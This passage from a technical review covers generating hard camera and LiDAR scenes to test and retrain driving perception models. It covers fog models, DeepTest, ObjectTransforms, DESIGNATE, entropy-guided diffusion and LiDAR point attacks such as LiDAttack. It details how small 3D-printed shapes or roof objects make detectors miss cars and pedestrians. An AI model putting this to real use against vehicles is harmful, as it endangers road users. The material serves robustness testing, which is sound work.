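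The budget should be based on the objects and the sensor, not the model. One way to set it is to show people objects altered at several budgets and choose the largest budget at which they still name almost all of the objects correctly. The budget may have to differ between objects, because a shift of 10 centimetres per point hardly changes a truck with 2,000 points but could make a cyclist and a pedestrian indistinguishable when each has only 20.

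## Making and checking hard camera scenes

A program can alter a camera image by anything from slightly adjusting single pixel values to generating a whole new street scene. A search with more freedom to alter the image can find more kinds of hard input, but it also more easily produces an image that no longer matches its labels.

| Alteration | What a search can vary | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every pixel value, within a budget | Unchanged |
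| Brightness, blur, fog, rain | One or a few settings per effect | Unchanged while the objects stay visible |
| Shift, scaling, rotation | A distance, a factor or an angle | Boxes have to move with the objects |
| Change to a single object | Its colour, or a new object painted inside its outline | Unchanged if the new object has the same class and size |
| Simulator scene | The position and direction of the camera and of other road users | Exported by the simulator, if it supports the task |
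| Generated image | The starting noise and the strength of the guidance | Only the class named in the prompt |

### Noise, blur and weather

Pixel noise gives a search the most values to vary. A nuScenes camera image has 1,600 by 900 pixels with three colour values each, so a gradient search adjusts about 4.3 million values at once. The noise doesn't move anything in the scene, so the labelled boxes stay correct. But few of the resulting patterns look like anything a camera would record. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on images like these helped with fine-grained noise but not with fog.

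Weather effects have far fewer settings. A standard formula for fog is

x′ = x · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where x is a pixel's colour in clear weather, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. At a density of 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. The developer needs a distance for every pixel, which can come from the LiDAR scan or from a network that estimates depth.

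If only one setting varies, the search doesn't need a gradient. The program can render the scene at 20 fog densities, for example, run the detector on each version, and keep the one with the highest uncertainty score. Varying fog, blur and brightness together makes a genetic or gradient-based search over the three settings more practical.

As fog thickens in an image, a detector's uncertainty about a pedestrian may rise until the detector no longer reports a box, which leaves no uncertainty to score. A search that scores only reported boxes will therefore stop just before the detector misses the pedestrian. If the original image is labelled, the labels give the position of every object, so the search can assign a missed object the highest possible score, provided a person can still see the object.

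DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks, guides its search by neuron coverage rather than uncertainty. Neuron coverage here is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds 0.2. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images, so their results don't directly measure how well a network finds or names objects. The tool can change an image's brightness and contrast, blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate it, and add fog or rain made with Photoshop filters. It applies two changes at a time and keeps the new image if it raises coverage. On the convolutional part of one network, 100 original images activated 46% of the units. Applying seven changes separately at ten strengths each raised this to 75% with 7,000 images, and the guided search reached 88% with 254 images.

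The tool flags an altered image as an error if the squared difference between the predicted and human steering angles exceeds a multiple of the network's average squared error on unaltered images. With a multiple of five, it flagged 6,339 cases, 4,112 of them from one network in fog.

Tian and colleagues then retrained one of the networks on its original data plus fog and rain images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. The researchers chose the added images at random, without using neuron coverage, taking 66% of the fog and rain versions of one recording. They tested on the other 34%, so nearly identical neighbouring frames were probably in both the training and test sets.

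The retrained network also did better on rainy frames than on clear ones (0.07 against 0.09), possibly because it had trained on rainy frames from this recording but no clear ones. Retraining another copy on the clear frames would have shown how much of the improvement came from the weather effects and how much from training on more images of the same road.

### Changing one object at a time

A developer can test whether a detector relies too much on a traffic cone's colour by changing only the cone, since changing the whole image would also alter the other objects and the background. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025) does this by cutting out an object along its outline, randomly shifting its hue, saturation or brightness, and putting it back in the same place, so its bounding box still fits exactly.

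The researchers took 10,000 images from nuImages, a collection of labelled street photographs from the makers of nuScenes. They used 6,999 for training, 1,515 for validation and 1,484 for testing. They made 97,778 altered images from the training images, about 14 per original, and trained the detector YOLOv8x on three versions of the data. The table shows mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

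| Class | Original images | With whole-image colour changes | With object colour changes | Gain from object changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.407 | +0.023 |
| Barriers | 0.359 | 0.371 | 0.397 | +0.038 |
| Cones | 0.350 | 0.344 | 0.382 | +0.032 |
| Pedestrians | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.314 | +0.016 |
| Vehicles | 0.528 | 0.524 | 0.533 | +0.005 |

Each detector trained for 100 passes through its dataset, so the one trained on the dataset enlarged with object changes processed at least 9.8 million images, counting repeats, compared with about 0.7 million for the one trained on the original set. Some of the 0.023 gain could therefore come from longer training. The whole-image version would be a good control if it also contained 97,778 images, but the paper doesn't give its size. YOLOv8's standard settings already include random whole-image colour changes, which might be why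 adding more made no difference.

The detector trained on object changes was also less uncertain, with up to 20% less variance in its boxes and confidence scores over ten dropout passes, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. The colour changes were random, so this is evidence that uncertainty can fall without uncertainty guidance. A guided version would have to do better than random changes. One test would be to try 50 random colours per object, train on the 14 that make the detector least sure, and compare the result with training on 14 random colours for the same length of time.

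The same paper also turns colour changes into an uncertainty score for a detector already in use. The program recolours each detected object several times, reruns the detector, and computes

U = 0.25 · U_box + 0.75 · U_class

where U_class is the variance of the confidence score and U_box is the average variance of the box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height. On the test images, the variance of the confidence was on average 4.2 times higher for false detections than for true ones, and the variance of the box height was 11.4 times higher. The researchers then removed detections with a score above a limit.

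| Lowest confidence accepted | Limit on U | True detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 3,719 | 685 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the filter removed 32% of the false detections and 5% of the true ones. The top and bottom rows give the most informative comparison. Accepting almost every candidate and then filtering by U gave 807 more true detections and 30 fewer false ones than the ordinary confidence threshold, so the score contains information that confidence lacks. But the researchers found the two weights by a grid search on the test images, which makes the separation look better than it would on new images. They recommend a separate calibration set for practical use.

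A developer can't simply copy the limits either. The published averages imply a U of about 0.02 for a typical false detection, but if 32% of false detections exceeded 0.146, the average would be at least 0.046. Unless the two tables cover different detections, the researchers must have rescaled the variances before adding them. The whole check ran at five frames per second on an L4 graphics card, which is slow for a car but fast enough for searching an archive.

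Hue shifts can make pedestrians' skin and hair look unnatural, so the researchers used a diffusion model to paint new people into the outlines of existing ones. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. This produced 2,072 images. The paper describes the results as similar to those for colour changes but gives no numbers.

### Searching a simulator

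A simulator can put a car behind a parked van, which recolouring can't do, and it also provides labels showing which pixels belong to which object. But simulated streets look artificial, so a network may fail on them for reasons that don't apply on real roads.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, address this with a method called DESIGNATE. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained together with a second network that learns to tell its output from real images. One search step works as follows:

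1. A genetic algorithm picks a position and direction for the car in AirSim, a driving simulator.
2. AirSim exports a map that gives the class of every pixel in the car's view.
3. The GAN turns this map into a realistic street scene. It learned to do so from Cityscapes, a set of photographs from European cities with such maps.
4. The tested network assigns a class to every pixel of the new image, and the program computes the IoU for the pixels that belong to cars.
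5. The program compares the image's feature vector with those in an archive. It adds the image if it is different enough from all the others. If not, the image can still replace its nearest neighbour in the archive, provided the network does worse on it.

Each label map exists before its image, so nobody has to label the images. A run with 12 candidates in each of 100 generations produces 1,200 images. The search looks for low IoU and high variety. It doesn't use or need uncertainty, since the simulator supplies the correct label for every pixel.

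For retraining, Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, trained for 100 passes, and repeated the process ten times. They tested on 500 real Cityscapes images. The table gives the car IoU per image.

| Retraining data | Lower quartile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Original images, 100 more passes | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
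| With weather changes (TACTIC) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| With random simulator scenes and the GAN | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| With a search for errors only | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| With a search for errors and variety, without the GAN | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| With a search for errors and variety (DESIGNATE) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

This is stronger evidence than the DeepTest or ObjectTransforms results, because the test images are real and the comparison includes both longer training and random scenes. Longer training alone accounts for 0.02 of the 0.08 gain in the median. Searching only for errors beat random scenes by just 0.01, and searching for variety as well added another 0.04. A developer who replaces the error with an uncertainty score should therefore keep the archive, since the hardest scenes help little if they all show the same junction.

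The row for weather changes is less damning than it looks, because the test used ordinary Cityscapes images and couldn't show whether the network had improved in snow. The weather changes came from TACTIC, an existing tool that uses a GAN to turn photographs into night, rain or snow scenes. The experiment also measures car pixels, not detected objects. Two overlapping cars form one region in a pixel map, so a network can score well without telling them apart.

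Many simulators don't export the labels that a particular task needs. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, changed DESIGNATE to work without them, and one of their variants steers the search by Monte Carlo dropout. This makes it a direct test of uncertainty guidance in scene generation, although the scenes show Mars. The network classifies pixels as soil, sand, bedrock or rock for a rover. Four scores that need no labels took the place of the true error:

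- Flipping: mirror the image and compare the new prediction with the mirrored old one.
- Noise: add random noise and compare the predictions before and after.
- Surprise: measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training data.
- Dropout: average the variance of the prediction over all pixels and five passes.

The table shows how well the network did on the images that each search found. A lower IoU means harder images.

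| Search guided by | Median of the mean IoU per image |
|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 |
| Noise | 0.48 |
| Surprise | 0.50 |
| True error (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.63 |
| Nothing (random scenes) | 0.64 |

Dropout hardly helped, while flipping found harder images than the true error did. Attaoui and Pastore explain that when the two predictions from flipping disagree, at least one must be wrong, whereas high dropout variance doesn't guarantee an error. Averaging over the whole image probably hurt too, since it hides small rocks among the sand.

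The result may also reflect a mistake. The search minimises its score, and the paper defines the dropout score as the variance itself, so the program as written would have looked for images on which the network was confident. The printed formula for the surprise score has the same problem, yet that search clearly found hard images, which suggests that the code reverses the sign and the paper omits this. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence against dropout. It is better evidence for scores that compare predictions across altered copies of an image, as ObjectTransforms does with colour changes.

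Attaoui and Pastore report that retraining on images from any of the four searches beat retraining on random ones, and that the search based on flipping matched the one guided by true error. They could use their own simulator's labels for this comparison. A developer whose simulator produces no labels would have to label the whole archive by hand, and would lose the automatic labels that make generated scenes attractive.

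### Steering a diffusion model by entropy

A diffusion model can draw scenes that no simulator contains. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steer one with the entropy of the classifier they are training. They tested the method on photographs with a single class label, not on detection or driving. Each image takes many repetitions of these steps:

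1. Start with random noise and a class name such as "school bus".
2. Let the diffusion model predict the noise ε in the current image xₜ, given the class name.
3. Estimate what the finished image would look like: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ξₜ) · ε) / √ξₜ. The coefficient ξₜ rises towards 1 as the image gets cleaner.
4. Run the classifier on x̂₀ and compute the predictive entropy H.
5. Find the change to xₜ that raises H fastest, and add it to the direction in which the model would move anyway.
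6. Remove a little noise along the combined direction and return to step 2.

With ξₜ = 0.64, for example, a value of 0.5 with a predicted noise of 0.3 gives an estimate of (0.5 − 0.6 · 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.4. The estimate is needed because a classifier can't say anything useful about an image that is still mostly noise. The combined direction in step 5 is

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + ω · ∇H(f(x̂₀))

where y is the class, f is the classifier and ω is the strength of the guidance. The first part pulls the image towards things that look like a school bus, and the second towards school buses that the classifier isn't sure about. At ω = 0, the diffusion model works as usual. The paper also gives a version for the predicted noise with the same plus sign. Since the sampler subtracts that noise, a developer who copies this version literally would lower the entropy.

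Generation alternates with training. The classifier first trains on ordinary generated images until its accuracy on real validation images stops improving. The program then generates a batch with entropy guidance, adds it to the training set, and resumes training. This keeps the images matched to the classifier's current weaknesses. Early generated school buses were grey or oddly coloured, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that images the classifier got wrong when they were added had often been easier earlier in training, so a batch chosen once at the start would have missed them.

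With the same number of training steps, 400,000 images made with the new method worked as well as 3 million generated in advance on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 640,000 images made with the new method worked better than 13 million generated in advance.

Training on real photographs was still much better, with 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100 compared with 74.3% for the best run on guided images, and 82.6% compared with 55.1% on the full ImageNet. Guided images did better on drawings and other unusual renderings of the same classes, with 57.2% compared with 44.6% for real images on one test set for the full ImageNet. These experiments don't cover adding generated images to an existing set of real ones, which is what developers of driving systems want to do.

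The alternative to guidance is to generate many images and keep the most uncertain ones. Keeping the top 130,000 out of 2.4 million means generating 18 times as many images as needed, whereas guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate. The researchers estimate that guidance needs about a fifth as much computation for a similar result.

With both approaches, accuracy rose with the strength of the guidance up to a point and then fell, which Askari-Hemmat and colleagues attribute to harmful outliers with high entropy. Their mathematical analysis also predicts a limit for a linear classifier that trains only on the points nearest a decision boundary. That analysis assumes every point has a definite correct label, however close to the boundary it lies. A generated image may not have one, so the limit may come sooner when the guidance produces ambiguous objects.

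Using the method for a detector also requires bounding boxes, which a prompt like "a street with a cyclist" doesn't provide. Painting inside an existing outline, as ObjectTransforms does with pedestrians, would solve most of this problem. The entropy guidance could then change only the painted region and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. It would use the detector's class probabilities for the painted object's box instead of the classifier's.

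### Checking visibility, boxes and labels

Checking generated images matters more after a search than before it, because the search can concentrate the invalid ones. Suppose 2% of a generator's images are invalid, for example because they leave out a car that the label map contains. If the search keeps the 5% of images on which the network does worst, and all the invalid ones are among them, 40% of the selected images are invalid. The error rate measured on random output from the generator would still be about 2%.

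The first check is whether each object is still visible, since fog or darkness can hide it and shifting the image can push it out of the frame. For fog, the program can compute t for every object and drop the label, or the whole image, when too little contrast remains. For crops and shifts, it can require that, say, half of the object's pixels stay inside the image. Dropping only the label is risky, because leaving a half-visible pedestrian without a box trains the detector to ignore half-visible pedestrians.

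Attaoui and colleagues used several such rules in the street experiment, rejecting scenes without cars, scenes where cars fill 40% or more of the image, and scenes where the camera car is not on the road. Without the size limit, the camera car could be parked sideways against another car's door with little else in view, and the network would fail in a situation of no interest.

They also needed to check whether the GAN had drawn the cars in the label map. They thought only people could judge this reliably, so they built an automatic check as a substitute. The tested network processes both the simulator's own picture and the GAN's version, and the program rejects the scene if the car IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the GAN's version. They set this limit after looking at image pairs.

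This rule can reject good scenes and accept bad ones. If the network gets 0.7 on the simulator picture and 0.4 on the realistic one, the program rejects the scene, even if the GAN drew the car perfectly and the network failed to recognise it. If the network gets 0.05 on the simulator picture and 0 on the realistic one, the scene passes, even if the car is missing.

DeepTest has a similar weakness. For simple changes such as rotation, it only counts errors at settings where the network's average error stays close to that on unaltered images. It excludes other settings because a much larger error might mean that the correct steering angle has changed, but such an error might also mean that the network handles that setting badly. Both tools use the tested network to filter its own test images, so they tend to discard its worst failures. A different detector, trained on other data, would be a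 better filter.

Changes to an image's geometry, such as rotation, require new bounding boxes, while noise, fog and recolouring do not. The usual shortcut for rotation is to rotate the corners of the old box and draw a new upright box around them. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the image is rotated by 10 degrees, this gives a box of 57 by 105 pixels. For a roughly oval pedestrian, a tight box would be only 43 by 99. The IoU between the two is 0.71, so training on the shortcut's boxes teaches the detector to draw boxes that are too large. Rotating the object's outline and fitting a new box to it avoids the problem.

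Labels are the hardest to check automatically. ObjectTransforms filters its generated pedestrians with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable feature vectors, and keeps only images close to a reference description of a pedestrian. This filter catches a lamp post where a person should be, but it is less suited to detecting a child generated in an adult's outline, which leaves the bounding box far too tall. A similarity threshold also favours typical pedestrians over the unusual ones that are the reason for generating images.

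Tian and colleagues manually reviewed the cases DeepTest flagged and found 130 false alarms, where the network's steering was safe. This gives some idea of how often automatic labels are wrong.

| Alteration | Flagged cases | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Combinations from the guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
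| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall share is low mainly because fog makes up most of the total. Simple changes, which include shifts and rotations, had a false alarm rate about ten times that of fog. This would make sense if moving the picture changes the correct answer more often than adding haze does. The figures are a rough guide because the researchers were judging their own tool and call the review subjective. The figures also measure wrongly flagged steering errors, not the share of images that people would find invalid or impossible to label.

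A developer can estimate the share of invalid images by having people check a random sample of the search results. If they reject 10 of 200 images, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. The reviewers should name the object without seeing the image's inherited label, because seeing it would make it easy to agree with. Having several reviewers per image also lets the developer separate invalid images from ambiguous ones. If nobody can name the object, the image should be discarded. If seven out of ten reviewers say "cyclist" and three say "pedestrian", the image may be realistic but ambiguous, and the developer can use the votes as a label of 0.7 cyclist and 0.3 pedestrian.

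The same sample can show how far to trust an automatic filter, but the overall rate of agreement is a poor measure. Suppose people reject 20 of 200 images, and the filter rejects 30, including 14 of those 20. The two agree on 178 images, or 89%, but a filter that accepted everything would agree on 90%. The share of invalid images the filter catches (70%) and the number of valid images it rejects (16) are more informative. Those 16 should be checked again before they are deleted, because a filter that relies on a neural network is most likely to reject valid images that are hard to recognise.

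## Making and checking hard LiDAR scenes

A LiDAR returns points only where its laser pulses hit something, whereas a camera records a value for every pixel. An altered LiDAR scan therefore has to be consistent with the paths of the pulses as well as the shapes of the objects.

### What a sensor can return

A LiDAR fires its pulses in fixed directions. For a sensor at position o, a pulse with horizontal angle h and vertical angle a returns the point

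p = o + r · (cos a · cos h, cos a · sin h, sin a)

where r is the distance to the first surface in the pulse's path. The sensor fixes the angles, so the scene determines only r. The 80 points on the cyclist in the opening example have 240 coordinates, but a slightly different cyclist could change only the 80 distances, or make a pulse miss.

LiDAR rays spread out with distance. If neighbouring rays are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the gaps between them are 3.5 by 7 centimetres at 10 metres, and 14 by 28 centimetres at 40 metres. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall gets about 420 points at 10 metres but only 26 at 40. The rays that hit the pedestrian return no points from anything behind.

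Noise that freely changes all three coordinates can break these limits. If a program moves one of the 26 points 7 centimetres sideways, the point lies halfway between two rays, where the sensor never measures. If the program moves it 14 centimetres, the point lands on the next ray, which may already have a point at another distance, and a sensor that records only the first surface can't return both. Moving the point 7 centimetres along its own ray is realistic, because a slightly different surface would produce the same measurement.

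The simplest solution is to search over the distances r and keep the angles fixed. Alternatively, the program can move points freely, then assign each one to its nearest ray and keep only the point closest to the sensor on each ray. It then has to run the detector again, because this repair may have undone the effect of the change.

Gradient searches face another difficulty because many detectors first sort the points into a grid of voxels (small boxes) or pillars (vertical columns). If the cells are 10 centimetres wide, points at 0.36 and 0.39 metres both lie in the fourth cell, while a point at 0.41 metres lies in the fifth. The cell number is constant within a cell and jumps at the edge, so its gradient within the cell is zero and doesn't indicate that moving a point from 0.36 to 0.41 metres would change its cell. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in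 Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why standard gradient attacks suit LiDAR detectors badly. The obstacle is only partial, because many detectors also use each point's exact position within its cell, which does have a gradient.

### Ways to alter a scan

| Operation | Possible cause on the road | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shift points | Sensor vibration, an object moving during the scan | The points still lie on rays |
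| Add points | Fog, another car's laser, a deliberate attack | Each ray has only one point |
| Remove points | Snow, dirt on the sensor, something in the way | People can still recognise the object |
| Deform a surface | A dented door, luggage on a roof | The shape is possible for the class |
| Insert an object | Another road user | It stands on the road, touches nothing and hides what is behind it |
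| Simulate weather or a fault | Fog, rain, a dead laser | The camera image shows the same weather |

*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) suggests most of these causes for shifted, added and removed points. It also notes that snow removes points throughout a scene, whereas a passing leaf can hide half of one car. A program that removes points only from objects therefore imitates the leaf better than the snow.

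Removing points can make a label wrong. A KITTI scan has roughly 120,000 points, so a limit of 1.5% per scan allows the removal of about 1,800. A search that takes all of these from objects could erase dozens of distant pedestrians and leave their labels in place. A separate limit for each object, such as half of its points, prevents this.

To deform a surface, the developer represents the object as a mesh of small triangles, moves their corners and casts the laser rays again, so the new points lie on the rays. This takes more work than moving points directly because the developer first needs a surface. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) used a mesh this way to design an object that hides a car from a LiDAR detector when placed on the car's roof.

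Simulating weather takes few settings, as it does for camera images. Fog weakens a laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the share that returns from distance d is e^(−2βd), compared with e^(−βd) for the light that reaches a camera. At the fog density β of 0.03 per metre used in the camera example, 17% of the pulse survives the round trip to a pedestrian 30 metres away, and 0.2% at 100 metres. A program can delete the points whose reflections would be too weak for the sensor to detect and add a few near the car, where droplets reflect the light. To simulate a dead laser, the program only has to delete one horizontal row of points.

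### Measuring the size of a change

Two distances are common for comparing the original point cloud P with the altered one Q. Both start by finding, for each point, the nearest point in the other cloud. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari define them as follows:

- Chamfer distance: average these nearest distances from P to Q and from Q to P, and take the larger average
- Hausdorff distance: take the largest nearest distance in either direction

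Suppose an object has three points in a row, at 0, 1 and 2 metres.

| Change | Nearest distances, P to Q | Nearest distances, Q to P | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three points move up 0.1 m | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| The last point moves up 0.3 m | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| The last point disappears | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.33 m | 1 m |

Chamfer distance can't distinguish a small shift of every point from a large shift of one, so a developer who wants to prevent outliers should limit the Hausdorff distance too. Neither distance uses the sensor's position, so a sideways shift that puts every point between two rays can get the same score as a shift along the rays.

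Chamfer values from different papers can't be compared without the formula, because some researchers add the two averages and some square the distances. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali et al., 2026) gives no formula. In its KITTI results, doubling the allowed shift from 5 to 10 centimetres roughly triples the Chamfer distance, to 0.012, which suggests that the formula squares the distances.

### How detectors respond to altered points

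In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors under five attack settings. CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D use voxels, while PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt use pillars. Three of the settings add, shift or remove points to lower the detector's confidence, which combines the class probability with the fit of the box. A fourth weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection. The fifth, LiDAttack, needs only the detector's output.

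The table shows the percentage drop in average precision on nuScenes. The first number is for cars and the second for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Adding | Shifting | Removing | Feature attack | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels, older) | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels, newer) | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
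| PointPillars (pillars, older) | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| PillarNeSt (pillars, newer) | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

Shifted points hurt the voxel detectors most. Denser scans did not protect against shifts, and the gap between detectors was even wider on Waymo, a dataset recorded with 64 laser beams instead of 32. Average precision for cars on Waymo fell by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, compared with 9.4% for PointPillars and 18.6% for PillarNeSt.

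The newer detectors were not consistently more robust. PillarNeSt handled added points much better than PointPillars on cars, but did worse on pedestrians and riders when the attacks added, shifted or removed points. The percentages are relative to each detector's performance on clean scans, which differed widely. On clean nuScenes scans, PillarNeSt's mAP was 66.9 and PointPillars' was 35.9, so PillarNeSt can lose a larger share of its performance and still find more objects.

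Most of the additional errors were missed objects, and confidence often fell much less than average precision. When the attack removed points, average precision for cars fell by 15% to 26%, but average confidence fell by at most 5.9%. For CenterPoint, shifts cut average precision on pedestrians and riders by 85.8% but confidence by only 15.5%. For FocalFormer3D on cars, however, shifts lowered confidence (59.2%) more than average precision (38.9%). A search guided by confidence would therefore find some of these failures and miss others, depending on the detector.

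LiDAR-SHIELD, released in October 2026, is software for running such attacks. Its results contradict the July study on two points. Gkillas and colleagues attacked PointPillars and SECOND, a voxel-based detector. The table shows the share of its original mAP that each detector kept on KITTI.

| Attack | SECOND (voxels) | PointPillars (pillars) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each point by up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% |
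| Shift each point by up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% |
| Remove 0.5% of the points | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Remove 1.5% of the points | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| Add 300 points, each moving up to 0.5 m | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Add 300 points, each moving up to 0.7 m | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Here the pillar detector was far more sensitive to shifts. The same was true on scans from the driving simulator CARLA, where PointPillars kept 3.5% of its mAP at 10 centimetres and SECOND kept 73.2%. The studies differ in their datasets and in the goals of their attacks, and either difference could contribute to the contradiction. The detectors' output layers don't explain it, because each study includes a voxel and a pillar detector with the same type of output layer. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also found no clear relationship between a detector's design and its robustness. This evidence doesn't justify choosing pillars over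 voxels for robustness, so a developer needs to test the specific detector.

The other contradiction concerns LiDAttack. It had almost no effect in the July study, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to attacks of this kind. But in LiDAR-SHIELD, LiDAttack lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4 to 52.5, with 20 added points and up to 1,000 detector runs per object. A weak result may only mean that the search was poor. The last two rows of the table show this too. Any change that fits within 0.5 metres also fits within 0.7, so a perfect search would never do worse with the larger budget.

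Hi-ALPS avoids this problem by not searching at all. It applies the same five levels of change to every detector:

1. Shift random points in random directions.
2. Shift random points towards the centre of the object.
3. Shift the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or remove random points.
5. Add or remove points at the outside of the object.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari altered a quarter or half of the points on each object that six KITTI detectors had found. With half of the points altered, mAP changed little at level 1, fell to about 75% of its original value at level 2, and fell to less than half at level 5. Adding points was most harmful at level 4, and removing them was most harmful at level 5, where removal destroys the object's outline.

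The jump from level 1 to level 2 is partly a result of the settings. At level 1, a point could move by at most 1% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 5 centimetres for a car. At level 2, it could move to the centre of the box, which can be more than 2 metres away. A point moved that far would lie inside the car's body, where no laser pulse could reach it. The researchers suggest vibration or movement as possible causes, which is hard to believe for shifts of a metre or more. Still, unguided changes of the same size are a useful control for any search.

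### Searching with the detector's output alone

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAttack*, look for a small object that makes a detector miss or misname the road user next to it. The search begins with 20 candidates, each a handful of random points within 0.2 metres of the target. The program turns each candidate into a solid shape and scans it with a simulated LiDAR, so the detector only sees points that a sensor could return. It then runs the detector and gives each candidate a fitness, where S is the detector's confidence:

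- Target still recognised: 1 − S
- Target missed: (1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂)
- Target given another class: S + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance between the added points and the target, d₂ is the distance among the added points, and α and β are weights that can differ between the last two cases. The size of the object affects the fitness only once the detector has made an error. In the third case the fitness increases with confidence, so a pedestrian misclassified as a cyclist with confidence 0.9 scores higher than one misclassified with confidence 0.5. The search therefore covers the confident errors that an uncertainty-guided search avoids.

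A genetic algorithm improves the candidates for up to 1,000 generations, changing the fittest ones less often. After each generation, simulated annealing tries further random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search doesn't get stuck at a local optimum.

The paper's annealing rule needs correcting before use. As printed, it always accepts a candidate with lower fitness, and it multiplies by the temperature instead of dividing. The standard rule accepts a drop of Δ in fitness with probability e^(−Δ/T). The published temperatures, which fall from 300 to 1.4, are also too high for fitness values around 1. Even at 1.4, the standard rule would accept 93% of drops of 0.1. Starting T at 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 would suit this scale better.

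With ten added points, LiDAttack succeeded on 91% of the moderately difficult KITTI cars against the PointRCNN detector, 87% against PointPillars and 73% against PV-RCNN++. LiDAttack also tested 3D-printed versions of some of the shapes, each small enough to fit in a 20-centimetre cube, next to real targets. Indoors, the three detectors erred in 90%, 90% and 75% of cases. An ordinary flowerpot or box used instead caused errors in at most 15% of cases, so the shape mattered, not just the presence of another object. The effect depended on the viewing angle, and success rates fell sharply once the simulated shape turned by more than 10 degrees.

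Chen and colleagues also retrained the detectors, gradually raising the share of altered scans until further increases stopped helping, and then attacked them again. On moderately difficult objects, the retrained PointRCNN misidentified 24% under attack, compared with 8% without an attack. Before retraining, the attack had raised its error rate by 70 to 80 percentage points. Retraining lowered the error rates of PointPillars and PV-RCNN++ under attack by 50 to 60 points. But the researchers used LiDAttack for both training and testing, and didn't report how well the retrained detectors did on unaltered scans. They also didn't retrain a version with flowerpots and boxes, which might have taught the detectors to ignore small objects just as well.

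### Inserting whole objects

Adding a car to a scene is easier to justify than moving points, because cars can appear anywhere on a road. *A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator* added cars to scenes in 2018 using the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each simulated laser pulse, the game returned the position and class of the first surface hit, so the points came with labels. In a test of 555 car positions, most of the segmentation network's blind spots were far from the sensor, but some were close, where an error is more dangerous.

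For the retraining experiment, the researchers placed a car at each of 150 positions in 15 streets. They used separate streets for retraining and validation, so validation tested the network on familiar positions in unfamiliar surroundings.

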